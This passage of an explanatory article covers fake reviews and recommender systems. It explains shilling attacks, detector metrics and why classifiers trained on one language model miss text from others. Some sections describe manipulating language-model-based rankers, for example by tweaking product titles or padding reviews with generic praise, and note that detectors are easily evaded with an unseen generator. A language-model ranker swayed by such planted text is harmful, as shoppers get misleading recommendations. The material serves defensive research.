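# Detecting AI-written fake reviews in recommender systems, and why detectors built around one language model miss text from others

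## Fake reviews, recommender systems and text detectors

A fake review is an online review that misrepresents its author's experience of a product or service, or whose author does not exist. The practice is older than artificial intelligence. Osborne's *Five Stars Only* (2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who recruit reviewers through platforms such as Facebook and pay for five-star reviews with free products or commissions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made writing fake reviews nearly free. The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, 11% of all the reviews it received that year, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026).

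### Fake and machine-written

Whether a review is fake and whether a machine wrote it are separate questions. An AI-written review is a review whose text came from a language model, and it may be perfectly honest. Four invented reviews of the same kettle cover the possible combinations:

| | Honest | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the text** | "Had this since March. Lid's a bit stiff but it boils fast and no leaks." | "BEST kettle ever, buy it!!" (The writer got the kettle free in return for five stars and never plugged it in.) |
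| **A language model wrote the text** | "The kettle heats quickly and feels sturdy, although the lid takes some effort to open." (The buyer owns the kettle and had a chatbot translate notes from Portuguese.) | "As a busy parent, I love how quickly this kettle boils." (There is no parent. The seller controls the account.) |

AI-written reviews can be honest. Some non-native English speakers use AI tools to get the language of their reviews right, ABC News reported in December 2024 in *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Amazon and Trustpilot told reporters that they accept such help as long as the review reflects a genuine experience, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own copy. Legal definitions of a fake review vary, but the British consumer group Which? defines it as one not based on any genuine first-hand experience, regardless of how the text was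 written.

Fake reviews and machine-written reviews can also differ a lot in number. The Transparency Company, which uses software to detect fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services for a report that ABC News covered. It judged nearly 14% of them, about 10 million, likely to be fake, and was highly confident that a language model had written all or part of 2.3 million. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the fakes, so on these figures a perfect detector of machine writing would have missed most of the fraud. These are one company's estimates from 2024, and the machine-written share has probably grown since.

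Researchers have sometimes treated whether a review is fake and whether a machine wrote it as the same question. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach describe in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* how Salminen and colleagues used GPT-2 to write 20,000 product reviews in 2022 because they wanted reviews that were certain to be fake. Others then used that collection to test fake-review detectors. In such data, every fake review is machine-written and every genuine one is written by a person, so a high score is no evidence that the detector would catch fake reviews written by paid human reviewers.

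A purchase record doesn't show whether an AI-written review is genuine or fake. A vendor of AI detectors reported in TechRadar that 93% of the Amazon reviews it suspected of being wholly or partly AI-written were marked "verified purchase". Honest buyers who use chatbots to write their reviews would produce that pattern, but so would a seller who recruits reviewers and refunds their orders.

### How a language model writes a review

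A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and computes new probabilities, in which "the" has 0.77. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the text. A short review takes fewer than a hundred rounds.

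The same probabilities can also be used to measure how predictable a text is. Multiplying 0.44 by 0.77 shows that the model had about a 34% chance of continuing with "all the". Anyone who can run a model and see its probabilities can do this for a whole review. A model used this way is called a scoring model. Access can be a limitation, because developers of proprietary models let outsiders use them only through an app or a programming interface, while developers of open-weight models publish the numbers inside the network so that others can run it.

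Models write differently partly because their makers trained them on different text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further on many requests paired with suitable responses. Most developers then train the model to favor the kinds of answers that human or machine raters preferred. Chatbots are instruction-tuned models. The user's settings also affect the writing, especially the temperature, which governs how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

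Writing style varies between language models and with their settings. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human writing and found that a base model, a version of Llama 3.1, matched it best. When GPT-3.5 was used to continue text, it matched human writing very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared seven instruction-tuned models and found that models of the same family cluster together in style. The models' ranking also changed with the kind of text, so a ranking from news articles may not hold for reviews.

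Language models leave marks in their text that can identify which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of five chatbots wrote a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and traced most of the difference to word choice. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did the same for eight model families and reached 81%, against 12.5% for guessing. The classifier still got 56% right after they had a language model paraphrase the texts and removed layout, capitals and punctuation. Models from the same family were much harder to tell apart, and for pairs of Llama models accuracy was 61% to 72%, against 50% for guessing.

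Most texts in that study were longer than 50 words, and many reviews are shorter, so these figures are probably too optimistic for reviews. They also come from comparing models with one another, so they don't show whether all models share some other trace that human writing lacks. If there is no such trace, or only a faint one, a detector that has learned which words one model overuses may be of little use against another model.

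Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated review fraud in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews*. They gave three open-weight models a product's details, a genuine review for reference and the desired sentiment. Each model produced about 2,500 positive reviews for 500 poorly rated Amazon products, averaging 55 to 60 words. In the simulated data, they assigned these reviews to accounts that had earlier posted ordinary ones. Close reading would not have helped shoppers much. In a separate experiment by Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), reported in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, people correctly distinguished real reviews from AI-written ones 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing.

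Liu and colleagues treat a review as a combination of a user, a text, a star rating, a product and a time. The language model supplies only the text, so the fraudster still has to choose the other four, and those choices leave a record separate from the text.

### Recommender systems and shilling attacks

Besides showing reviews to shoppers, online shops feed ratings, and sometimes the review texts, into recommender systems, the software that chooses which products each visitor sees. One basic method, collaborative filtering, recommends items to a user based on the ratings and behaviour of other users. Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2024) write in their survey, *Review-based Recommender Systems*, that the method assumes two users whose tastes agreed in the past will probably agree again.

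The simplest version finds users with similar past ratings and averages their ratings of other items. Suppose Ana gave a tent 5 stars and a camping stove 4, and two other customers rated both items similarly. If those two gave a lamp 2 and 3 stars, the system predicts that Ana would give it 2.5 and doesn't recommend it to her.

A shilling attack adds fake user profiles to a recommender system to promote or demote an item, and the profiles need only ratings, not written reviews. The lamp's seller opens three accounts and rates the tent 5 stars and the stove 4 from each, so that the accounts look like Ana's, then gives the lamp 5 from each. Ana now has five neighbours, their average rating for the lamp is (2 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4, and the lamp moves up. One-star ratings would lower a competitor's lamp in the same way. A real shop has far more customers, and attackers would typically need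 fake profiles amounting to 1 to 5% of the total.

Many systems replace the averaging with a trained model. It learns a short list of numbers for each user, *P*, and another for each item, *Q*, and predicts the rating as *P* · *Q* + *b*. Here *P* · *Q* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant correction. The entries aren't labeled, but one in the user's list might roughly track how much the user cares about an item's weight, and the matching entry in the item's list how light the item is.

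Review-based recommenders compute a list of numbers for each user from the reviews that user has written, and one for each item from the reviews other people have written about it. They then either multiply the two lists or join them to the lists from the ratings. As Hasan and colleagues point out, reviews help because most users rate very few items, and a sentence about a stiff lid carries more information than a star rating. But using reviews also lets a shilling attacker shift predictions through the wording of a fake review as well as its stars, and language models have made that wording easy to produce.

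### What a detector can look at

A detector can draw on the wording of a text, its predictability, a watermark, or the behaviour of the account that posted it.

Detectors that rely on wording are classifiers trained to tell human text from machine text. They need only the review itself, which makes them practical on a large platform. According to *MD-ProTector* (2026), however, they can perform worse when the kind of text changes or when a different language model produced it. Methods based on predictability run the review through a scoring model and check whether the review's tokens are suspiciously probable. These methods may need no training examples, but developers have to choose the scoring model, and the fraudster may have used a different one.

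A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its output and can later test for. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes watermarking as a test for one particular model's text, and it works only if that model's developer takes part. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

Account behaviour covers who posted, when, about which products, and which other accounts did the same. Sherry He, a marketing professor at Michigan State University who has researched fake reviews, told ABC News that platforms should focus on it instead of discouraging honest users of AI. Outsiders mostly can't analyse this behaviour because they lack the platforms' data.

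Wording, predictability and watermarks are evidence of whether a machine wrote a review, while account behaviour is evidence of whether the review is fake. If a Portuguese speaker uses a language model to write an honest review of a kettle, a good text detector should flag the review and a good account check should pass it. If a paid reviewer who never plugged the kettle in writes a review without a language model, the text detector should pass it and the account check should flag it.

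### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector of AI-written text examines 100 reviews, and a language model wrote 10 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Human-written | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of targeted reviews that the detector catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine reviews, here the human-written ones, that it wrongly flags, which is 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that belong to the targeted class, here 8 of 17, or 47%. More than half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector clears 90% of the human reviews. Its overall accuracy of 89% hides this problem, and a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

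F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.59. If human-written reviews are the target class instead, F1 is 0.94. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is 0.76. Papers also report these scores as percentages.

Unlike these measures, AUC does not depend on where the developers set the threshold for flagging. It is the probability that the detector gives a random AI-written review a higher score than a random genuine one. The 10 AI-written and 90 genuine reviews in the table form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the AI-written review has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.9. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5 on average.

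Precision also depends on how common AI-written reviews are. If 50 of every 100 reviews were AI-written and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the detector would flag 40 AI-written reviews and 5 human ones, raising precision to 89%. A balanced test set can therefore overstate a detector's precision on a platform where machine text is rare. Trustpilot's automated systems caught 91% of the reviews it removed in 2025, but this figure is neither recall nor precision, because nobody knows how many fakes stayed up and some of the removed reviews may have been honest.

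### Machine writing in general, or one model's writing

A generator-focused detector, whose signal comes from one or a few known generators, can perform very well on those and still be useless on an unseen generator, meaning one that contributed no text to building or tuning it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that trained classifiers often learn quirks of a particular model or dataset and perform worse on new ones. Nobody can gather sample reviews from every model, because new ones appear too quickly, as *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

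The evidence is mixed. Schäfer and colleagues had six language models write 78,724 reviews from summaries of real Google reviews, and trained a classifier on them together with human reviews. The classifier's F1 was 99.98% on held-out reviews from the same collection. They then had three models not used in training write reviews from the same set of prompts, and F1 stayed above 99%, even on reviews of health apps. F1 fell to between 30% and 41% on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from an existing benchmark.

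Schäfer and colleagues lean toward thinking that the domain matters more than the generator, but this result does not prove that new generators are harmless or that new subjects make detectors fail. The benchmark differed from the training data in its generators and prompts as well as its subjects, and they concede that their own prompts may have left artefacts that the classifier relied on. Any such difference between a detector's training data and the data it is used on is a distribution shift. A new generator is one kind of shift, and a test that changes several things at once cannot show how much of the failure the new generator caused.

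## How AI-written reviews change what a recommender shows

A fake review can affect recommendations through its star rating, which feeds collaborative filtering, and through its text, which feeds review-based recommenders and newer systems that use a language model to rank products.

### The star rating

In the lamp example, the recommender simply averaged the neighbours' ratings. Most neighbourhood methods refine this in two ways. They give more weight to neighbours with more similar tastes, and they correct for people who rate everything highly by using each neighbour's deviation, which is the neighbour's rating of the item minus that neighbour's own average rating. The formula is:

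predicted rating = user's average + (sum of similarity × deviation) / (sum of similarities)

Suppose a user's average rating is 3.5, and two genuine neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.8, have rated a suitcase. One rated it a star below her own average (a deviation of −1) and the other rated it exactly at his (0). The prediction is

3.5 + (0.8 × −1 + 0.8 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0

Now the seller adds an account with a similarity of 0.9, which gives the suitcase a rating 1.5 stars above the account's average:

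3.5 + (0.8 × −1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.5) / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 3.5 + 0.22 ≈ 3.7

A single account has moved the suitcase from below the user's average to above it. The account wrote no text, so a text detector would have had nothing to examine.

Some kinds of collaborative filtering resist this better than others. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared neighbourhood methods with a class they call linear. A linear method's prediction is a weighted mixture of what it would predict from honest users alone and what it would predict from manipulators alone. Each new rating from a user is evidence about which of the two describes that user better, so the weight on the manipulators' data shrinks over time. They proved that the average distortion of the predictions is at most

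(1/*n*) × ln(1/(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the share of the data that comes from manipulators and *n* is the number of products the user has already rated. If manipulators supply 10% of the ratings, a system that would otherwise predict likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time stays at about 75% or better for users who have rated at least 21 products. If they supply half, the same formula requires about 140 products.

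Neighbourhood methods have no such guarantee, because a user's new ratings can push honest neighbours out of the group and leave the fake ones in. When Yan and Van Roy added manipulated ratings to Netflix data, the neighbourhood method's distortion far exceeded the bound, while two methods of the more robust kind stayed below it. However, the guarantee covers the average distortion over all products, and a seller only needs to distort the predicted ratings of one.

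Trained recommenders that multiply a user's list of numbers by an item's list are vulnerable too. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, had a language model play fake customers in three small collections of Amazon data, covering books, car products and pet supplies. They added one fake customer for every 20 real ones, so the pet supplies data had 44 fake customers and 880 real ones. In two recommenders that use only ratings, the predicted ratings of the products the fake customers promoted rose by 0.34 to 1.04 stars on average, and between 2% and 19% of users had a promoted product in their top ten recommendations.

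The language model contributes little to this effect. One much cruder kind of fake profile, made without a language model, raised predicted ratings by 0.28 to 1.02 stars in the same recommenders. When fake reviews influence recommendations through their ratings, easily generated text changes little, and the seller needs accounts.

### Honest reviews in a machine's words

Language models could make more difference through the text of reviews. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 200 studies, distinguish two ways of using language models in recommenders. The model can turn text into numbers that a conventional recommender uses, or it can produce the recommendations itself. Their examples of systems already in commercial use include Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.

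An honest reviewer who uses a chatbot changes the text that goes into a recommender system without changing the opinion behind it. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, measured the effect using 56,593 English-language TripAdvisor reviews, in which 6,920 users rated 1,969 hotels. The reviews date from 2002 to 2012, so people wrote all of them.

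AI-written reviews can come from users or from the platform. A user might draft a review and have a chatbot improve it. To simulate this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, each original review with its star ratings and asked for a coherent version that fit the ratings. A platform might generate the whole review, either to offer to a guest who doesn't feel like writing or to feed to the recommender without publishing it. For this case, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini no draft, only the ratings (overall and for things like cleanliness), the dates and the hotel's details. Both sets of AI reviews match real guests' ratings, so the experiment measures the effect of AI wording, not the effect of fraud.

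The AI reviews were more alike than the human ones. The human reviews contained about 193,000 distinct words, the user-side versions 103,000 and the platform-side versions 18,000. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, software that labels the main emotion in a text found 22 emotions in the human reviews, 14 in the user-side versions and 9 in the platform-side versions. Admiration was by far the most common emotion in the AI text.

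The recommender, a neural version of collaborative filtering, predicted a rating from the identities of the user and the hotel and the most recent earlier reviews by that user and of that hotel. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first turned each review into 384 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers held back each user's latest review and had the recommender predict its rating. In a second test, the recommender ranked a hotel the user had given five stars among 99 random hotels the user hadn't reviewed.

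The first two rows of the table give the error in stars. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, penalises large misses more than MAE, the mean absolute error. MRR@10 gives 1 point if the right hotel comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, down to 1/10 for tenth and nothing for lower places, and then averages over users. Random ordering would score about 0.03. NDCG@10 is similar but decreases more slowly as the right hotel moves down the list. The last four rows describe the ten hotels at the top of each list.

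| | No review text | Human text | User-side AI text | Platform-side AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.154 | 1.014 | 1.029 | 1.052 |
| MAE | 0.888 | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| MRR@10 | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| Hotel class (1–5 stars) | 3.740 | 3.813 | 3.789 | 3.764 |
| Popularity (number of reviews) | 25.2 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 26.4 |
| Helpful votes per review | 1.379 | 1.405 | 1.401 | 1.377 |
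| Number of regions | 7.54 | 7.50 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

Human text gave the best predictions. Both user-side and platform-side AI text reduced the rating error significantly compared with no text, but their gains in ranking were not statistically significant. On the business measures, the recommender with human text suggested higher-class and more popular hotels. Ziv and colleagues count both as improvements, though a platform that wants to give lesser-known hotels a chance might not want to favor popular ones. On helpful votes, user-side text came close to human text, while platform-side text did no better than no text.

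The RMSE gap between human and user-side text is only 0.015 stars, but that is 1.5%, and Ziv and colleagues point out that gains of 1 to 2% have produced measurable business results at large companies. This is the gap when every reviewer uses a chatbot, so a platform where a minority do would presumably lose less accuracy.

They then trained the recommender on one kind of text and tested it on the other, using the platform-side reviews. The recommender trained on human text did as well on AI text (RMSE 1.011) as on human text (1.014). The one trained on AI text did worse on both, with an RMSE of 1.052 on AI text and 1.041 on human text. The hotels it recommended also had slightly fewer stars on average, 3.76 or 3.77 against 3.81. In this experiment, AI text made the recommender worse when used for training, but not when it appeared only at test time.

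Asking for a particular tone improved the platform-side reviews. RMSE fell from 1.052 with neutral reviews to 1.030 with encouraging ones, 1.037 with constructive ones and 1.038 with critical ones, and the differences from human text in hotel class and helpful votes were no longer significant. Since praise and criticism both helped, and all three sets had larger vocabularies than the neutral one, variety of wording may explain the gain better than tone does.

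Ziv and colleagues advise platforms to detect AI text and filter or adjust it before training, but their own results give reason for caution about filtering. Removing all review text raised RMSE by 0.125 compared with user-side AI text, about eight times the increase from the chatbots' polishing. A platform that removes honest reviews because AI worded them could make its predictions worse overall, unless it has plenty of human reviews left for the same users and hotels. These results come from one language model, one recommender and hotel reviews averaging 188 words, so they may not apply to short product reviews.

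### Reviews written to mislead

Fraudulent text can do more damage, although most of the evidence comes from text that researchers tailored to a particular recommender. In *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (2023), Chiang, Chen and colleagues added one generated review to each of 500 items in each of four collections, three from Amazon and one from Yelp. They measured the average change in each item's predicted rating among users who had not rated it.

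Adding a tailored fake review raised the predicted rating by 0.23 to 0.43 stars in a recommender that uses only review text, and by 0.04 to 0.19 stars in two that also use the identities of users or items. Adding a copy of a genuine five-star review raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03 stars in all three. The praise itself therefore had little effect, and most of the increase came from wording that suited the recommender. A fake review from an ordinary chatbot would probably have an effect closer to the copied review's. Tailoring a review required access to the recommender's predictions, which a shop can restrict.

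Chiang and colleagues retrained the recommenders with generated reviews in the training data. This reduced the effect of such reviews by at least 51% in the text-only recommender and by at least 61% and 92% in the other two, while predictions for ordinary products stayed as accurate as before. The tests used reviews from the same generator, plus copied and lightly edited human ones, so it is an open question whether the protection would hold against reviews from another language model. The same question applies to text detectors.

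Gu and colleagues also had their simulated customers write reviews, which they tested on two recommenders that combine text with user and item identities. The predicted ratings of the promoted products rose by 0.06 to 0.27 stars, much less than in the rating-only recommenders, and at most 2.7% of users had a promoted product in their top ten. To measure how much the text contributed, they kept the fake ratings for books and replaced the review data with random numbers. The share of users with a promoted book in their top ten fell from 1.1% to 0.7% in one recommender and from 0.63% to 0.58% in the other. The effect of the wording thus depends on how the recommender combines text with ratings.

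Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of manipulation, because promoting a handful of products leaves nearly all the other predictions unchanged. In the second of those recommenders, adding the fake customers changed RMSE for books by only 0.004.

### When a language model does the ranking

Fake profiles can have almost no effect on recommenders built around a language model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, tested one that represents a user's history by the titles of past purchases. For three Amazon categories, they measured exposure, the share of users who see a given product among their top 50 recommendations. Exposure started between 0.29% and 0.45%, and four kinds of fake profile left it roughly unchanged or slightly lower. Small changes to the wording of a product's title, which the seller controls, raised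 it to between 1.1% and 1.9%, roughly four times the starting level.

Those recommenders did not use reviews. Newer ones do, and their weakness is repetition. *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied recommenders in which a language model searches a shop, collects products with their reviews and ranks them for the user. In its data from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao, only about 20% of the review text, by length, mentioned anything concrete about the product, such as its battery life. The rest was general praise, emotion and the like.

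The researchers then took whichever product the language model had ranked last and added generic praise to some of its reviews. The praise contained no product facts or instructions to the model. With both language models they tested, the product climbed the ranking on average over 20 product categories, and it climbed further when more reviews contained the praise.

Generic praise needs no tailoring, unlike the wording in the study by Chiang and colleagues, and any chatbot can produce unlimited amounts of it. Such praise is hard to detect because honest customers write it too.

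Hou and colleagues' defence extracts claims about concrete features from the reviews, merges claims that mean the same thing and gives the ranking model only the resulting list. It doesn't try to work out who wrote each review. Fifty reviews that call a suitcase wonderful have no effect, and fifty that call its wheels sturdy count as one claim. They report that this reduced the manipulation in a plain language model and in four agent-based recommenders. The defence doesn't check whether claims are true, so one false statement about the wheels would still get through. Merging also discards the fact that fifty independent customers agree, which is useful information when the customers are real.

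### Where a missed fake does the most harm

The formula for neighbourhood predictions shows why the same fake can be serious for one product and harmless for another. Suppose again that the user's average is 3.5. Taken together, the genuine neighbours have a similarity of 0.8 and rated the suitcase half a star below their own averages, and the fake account from the example joins them.

| Genuine neighbours who rated the item | Prediction without the fake | Prediction with the fake |
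|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the fake account is the only neighbour who has rated the item, the prediction is 5.0.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in trained recommenders. Their fake customers gained more exposure for products in the least popular fifth than for random ones. Users in the least active fifth were also more likely than average to see the promoted product, probably because the recommender had little other data on them. The researchers had dropped products and users with fewer than five interactions, so their data included no brand-new products, for which the effect would presumably be even larger.

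By contrast, the title changes that Zhang and colleagues tested increased exposure more for popular products than for unpopular ones in all twelve comparisons. A recommender doesn't average a title with anything, so a long record of genuine ratings doesn't dilute its effect. The rule about thinly rated products applies where a recommender pools ratings or reviews. A platform whose language model ranks products from descriptions can't assume that its bestsellers are safe.

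The number of fakes a detector misses is at best a rough guide to the damage. Two detectors with the same recall can lead to very different recommendations if one of them misses fakes mainly on new products, which is a reason to measure the recommendations as well as the detector. A platform with limited staff to check doubtful cases would do well to start with products that have few ratings.

Mistaken removals also do the most harm there. If a detector wrongly deletes the critical neighbour from the original example, the prediction rises from 3.0 to 3.5, which is most of the increase the fake caused. A platform can reduce the harm from both kinds of error by giving suspicious accounts less weight instead of deleting them. Wang and colleagues' LoRec system does this during training, using a language model's estimate of how likely each user is to be a fraudster. In the suitcase example, halving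 the fake account's weight lowers the prediction from 3.7 to 3.4. If there is no fake and the platform mistakenly halves the honest critic's weight, the prediction is 3.2, compared with 3.5 if it deletes the critic.

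## Classifiers trained on text from known language models

To give suspicious reviews less weight, a recommender system needs a score for each review. The most common way to get this score from the wording alone is to train a neural network to distinguish reviews written by people from reviews written by a language model.

### Building the collection

The human reviews ideally predate ChatGPT, because newer ones may include unlabelled machine text. For the machine reviews, the builder has a language model write a counterpart to each human review, about the same product and with the same star rating and a similar length. Without this matching, the classifier can learn differences in product, rating or length instead of authorship. If the human reviews were mostly about kettles and the machine ones mostly about hotels, a classifier that looked for the word "kettle" would score very well without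 being able to detect machine-written text.

The builder also has to decide how to generate the reviews. A bare prompt gives only the product and the rating, while a few-shot prompt adds some genuine reviews to imitate. Some builders have the model paraphrase each human review, and others first train it on thousands of genuine reviews so that it picks up their style. Thorat and Caines (2025) point out in *DACTYL* that most existing collections use prompts without examples, and that the two leading ones contain no text from models with this extra training. A fraudster could easily use both few-shot prompts and extra training.

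### Training and the threshold

The usual choice of network is RoBERTa, a version of the language model BERT trained for longer and on more data. BERT learned by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next word, so it uses the words on both sides of a gap, which suits it to judging a finished text. These networks are small by current standards. Thorat and Caines describe a 2025 contest in which the best team used a cut-down RoBERTa with 82 million parameters and caught 97.7% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

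RoBERTa turns a review into a list of numbers, *h*. The builder adds a final layer that computes a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that a machine wrote the review:

*f* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, and the network learns both. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) uses a layer of this kind.

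Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *f* for a machine-written review and −ln(1 − *f*) for a human one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the review is machine-written and 2.3 if it is human, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. After each small batch of reviews, the training software adjusts the weights to lower the loss. This is called fine-tuning because RoBERTa starts from what it learned earlier and needs only small changes. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) used three passes through the data with standard settings.

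Finally, the builder sets a threshold above which the classifier flags a review. The default is 0.5, but a builder who worries about accusing honest customers can raise it until, say, only 1% of human reviews in a separate sample exceed it. That sample has to resemble the text the classifier will be used on. Thorat and Caines trained one set of classifiers with cross-entropy and another with a loss that rewards ranking machine texts above human ones. The cross-entropy classifiers did slightly better on student essays from the researchers' own collection. On essays from other sources, the best cross-entropy classifier wrongly flagged 91% of the human essays, compared with 0.7% for the best classifier trained with the ranking loss.

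### Features defined by hand

An older approach measures style with hand-defined features. One is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "great kettle, great price" scores 3/4. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists it alongside the average and spread of sentence lengths, the rate of hedges such as "perhaps", and the use of contractions. Machine text tends to repeat words more, vary less in sentence length and use "do not" rather than "don't". For reviews, *Improving trust in online reviews* adds readability indices, sentiment and the mix of parts of speech. A simple classifier, such as a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), then turns the measurements into a score.

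A classifier that uses features such as sentence-length variation and type-token ratio takes little compute, and a moderator can see why it flagged a review. But a 50-word review may have only three or four sentences, too few to give a good estimate of how much the writer varies sentence length. The type-token ratio also falls as a text gets longer, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Anshuman, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features*, compensated for weak features by using many of them. They computed 13,539 features, nearly all of them counts of words, phrases and character sequences, and kept the 1,368 most useful. A combination of four classifiers reached 95.4% accuracy on the dataset that Salminen and colleagues made with GPT-2 in 2022, which has 20,216 generated and 20,216 human-written reviews.

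That figure is probably too high even for GPT-2. Before setting aside the test reviews, Anshuman and colleagues ran a cleaning step that discards "noisy" examples, which cut the collection from 40,432 reviews to 21,905. Such a step mostly removes reviews that resemble the other class and are therefore hard to classify. They also expanded contractions at the start, which removed one of the cues listed above.

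A fine-tuned transformer does only slightly better on this collection. According to Thorat and Caines, the RoBERTa classifier in the original 2022 study reached a macro-F1 of 97, compared with 95 for a classical method. GPT-2's word choice seems to have been enough to identify its text.

### The odds a classifier learns

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 2% of human reviews, 40% of the reviews by language model A and 3% of those by language model B. A builder trains a classifier on 1,000 human reviews and 1,000 from model A, so the phrase occurs in 20 human reviews and 400 from A. If the phrase is the only thing the classifier can see, it has to give all 420 reviews the same score, and their total loss is

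−400 ln *f* − 20 ln(1 − *f*)

This is smallest when *f* = 400/420, or about 0.95, which is simply the share of these reviews that model A wrote. The same reasoning applies to any text, however many cues it contains. With equal numbers of human and machine reviews, the classifier with the lowest possible loss gives each text the score

*f* = p(text | A) / (p(text | A) + p(text | human))

where p(text | A) is the probability that model A produces that text. Rearranging gives

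*f* / (1 − *f*) = p(text | A) / p(text | human)

The right-hand side is the odds that the text came from A rather than a person. Physicists use the same result to compare collections of particle collisions, and *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) contains a short proof. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) explains that no test for text from A is more accurate than ranking texts by these odds, at the same false positive rate.

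The formula doesn't include model B. Two classifiers that agree on the score of every human review and every review from A have the same loss, even if one flags every review from B and the other flags none, so training gives no reason to prefer the first.

With equal numbers of human and machine reviews, flagging the phrase catches 40% of A's reviews and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, for a precision of 40 / (40 + 2), or 95%. It catches 3% of B's reviews, for a precision of 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%, when flagging reviews at random would give 50%. If only one review in ten is machine-written, precision falls to 69% for A and 14% for B.

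A classifier can catch more than 40% by combining many such cues. Suppose there are ten phrases with the same frequencies, each appearing independently of the others. Each phrase present multiplies the odds by 40/2 = 20, and each one absent multiplies them by 60/98, or about 0.61. A review with one of the ten has odds of 20 × 0.61⁹, or about 0.24, and passes. A review with two has odds of 20² × 0.61⁸, or about 8, and the classifier flags it.

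| Phrases known to the classifier | Phrases needed for a flag | Share of A's reviews caught | Share of B's reviews caught | Share of human reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 2 | 95% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 99.6% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

With twenty phrases, the classifier is almost perfect on A's reviews but misses 98% of B's. Adding phrases has made it slightly worse on B because the threshold shifted to fit A's reviews. Its accuracy would be above 99% on a test set of human reviews and A's reviews, so that test would not reveal that it misses most of B's.

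Real models share some phrasing, so most pairs fall between these extremes. If B used five of the twenty phrases as often as A does, the classifier would catch 46% of B's reviews. If B used ten of them that often, it would catch 87%. Differences in overlap would help explain why a classifier may work on text from a model in the same family but fail on text from another company's model.

Kristanto and colleagues describe machine text as a family of distributions, one for each combination of model, prompt and settings, so the same model with a new prompt can count as a different generator. They also use the theory of distribution shift to bound a classifier's error on new text. That error is at most the error on familiar text, plus half a measure of the distance between the two kinds of text, plus a term for how well any single classifier could handle both. Because this is only an upper bound,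 a large distance allows for failure but doesn't guarantee it.

### What real classifiers pick up

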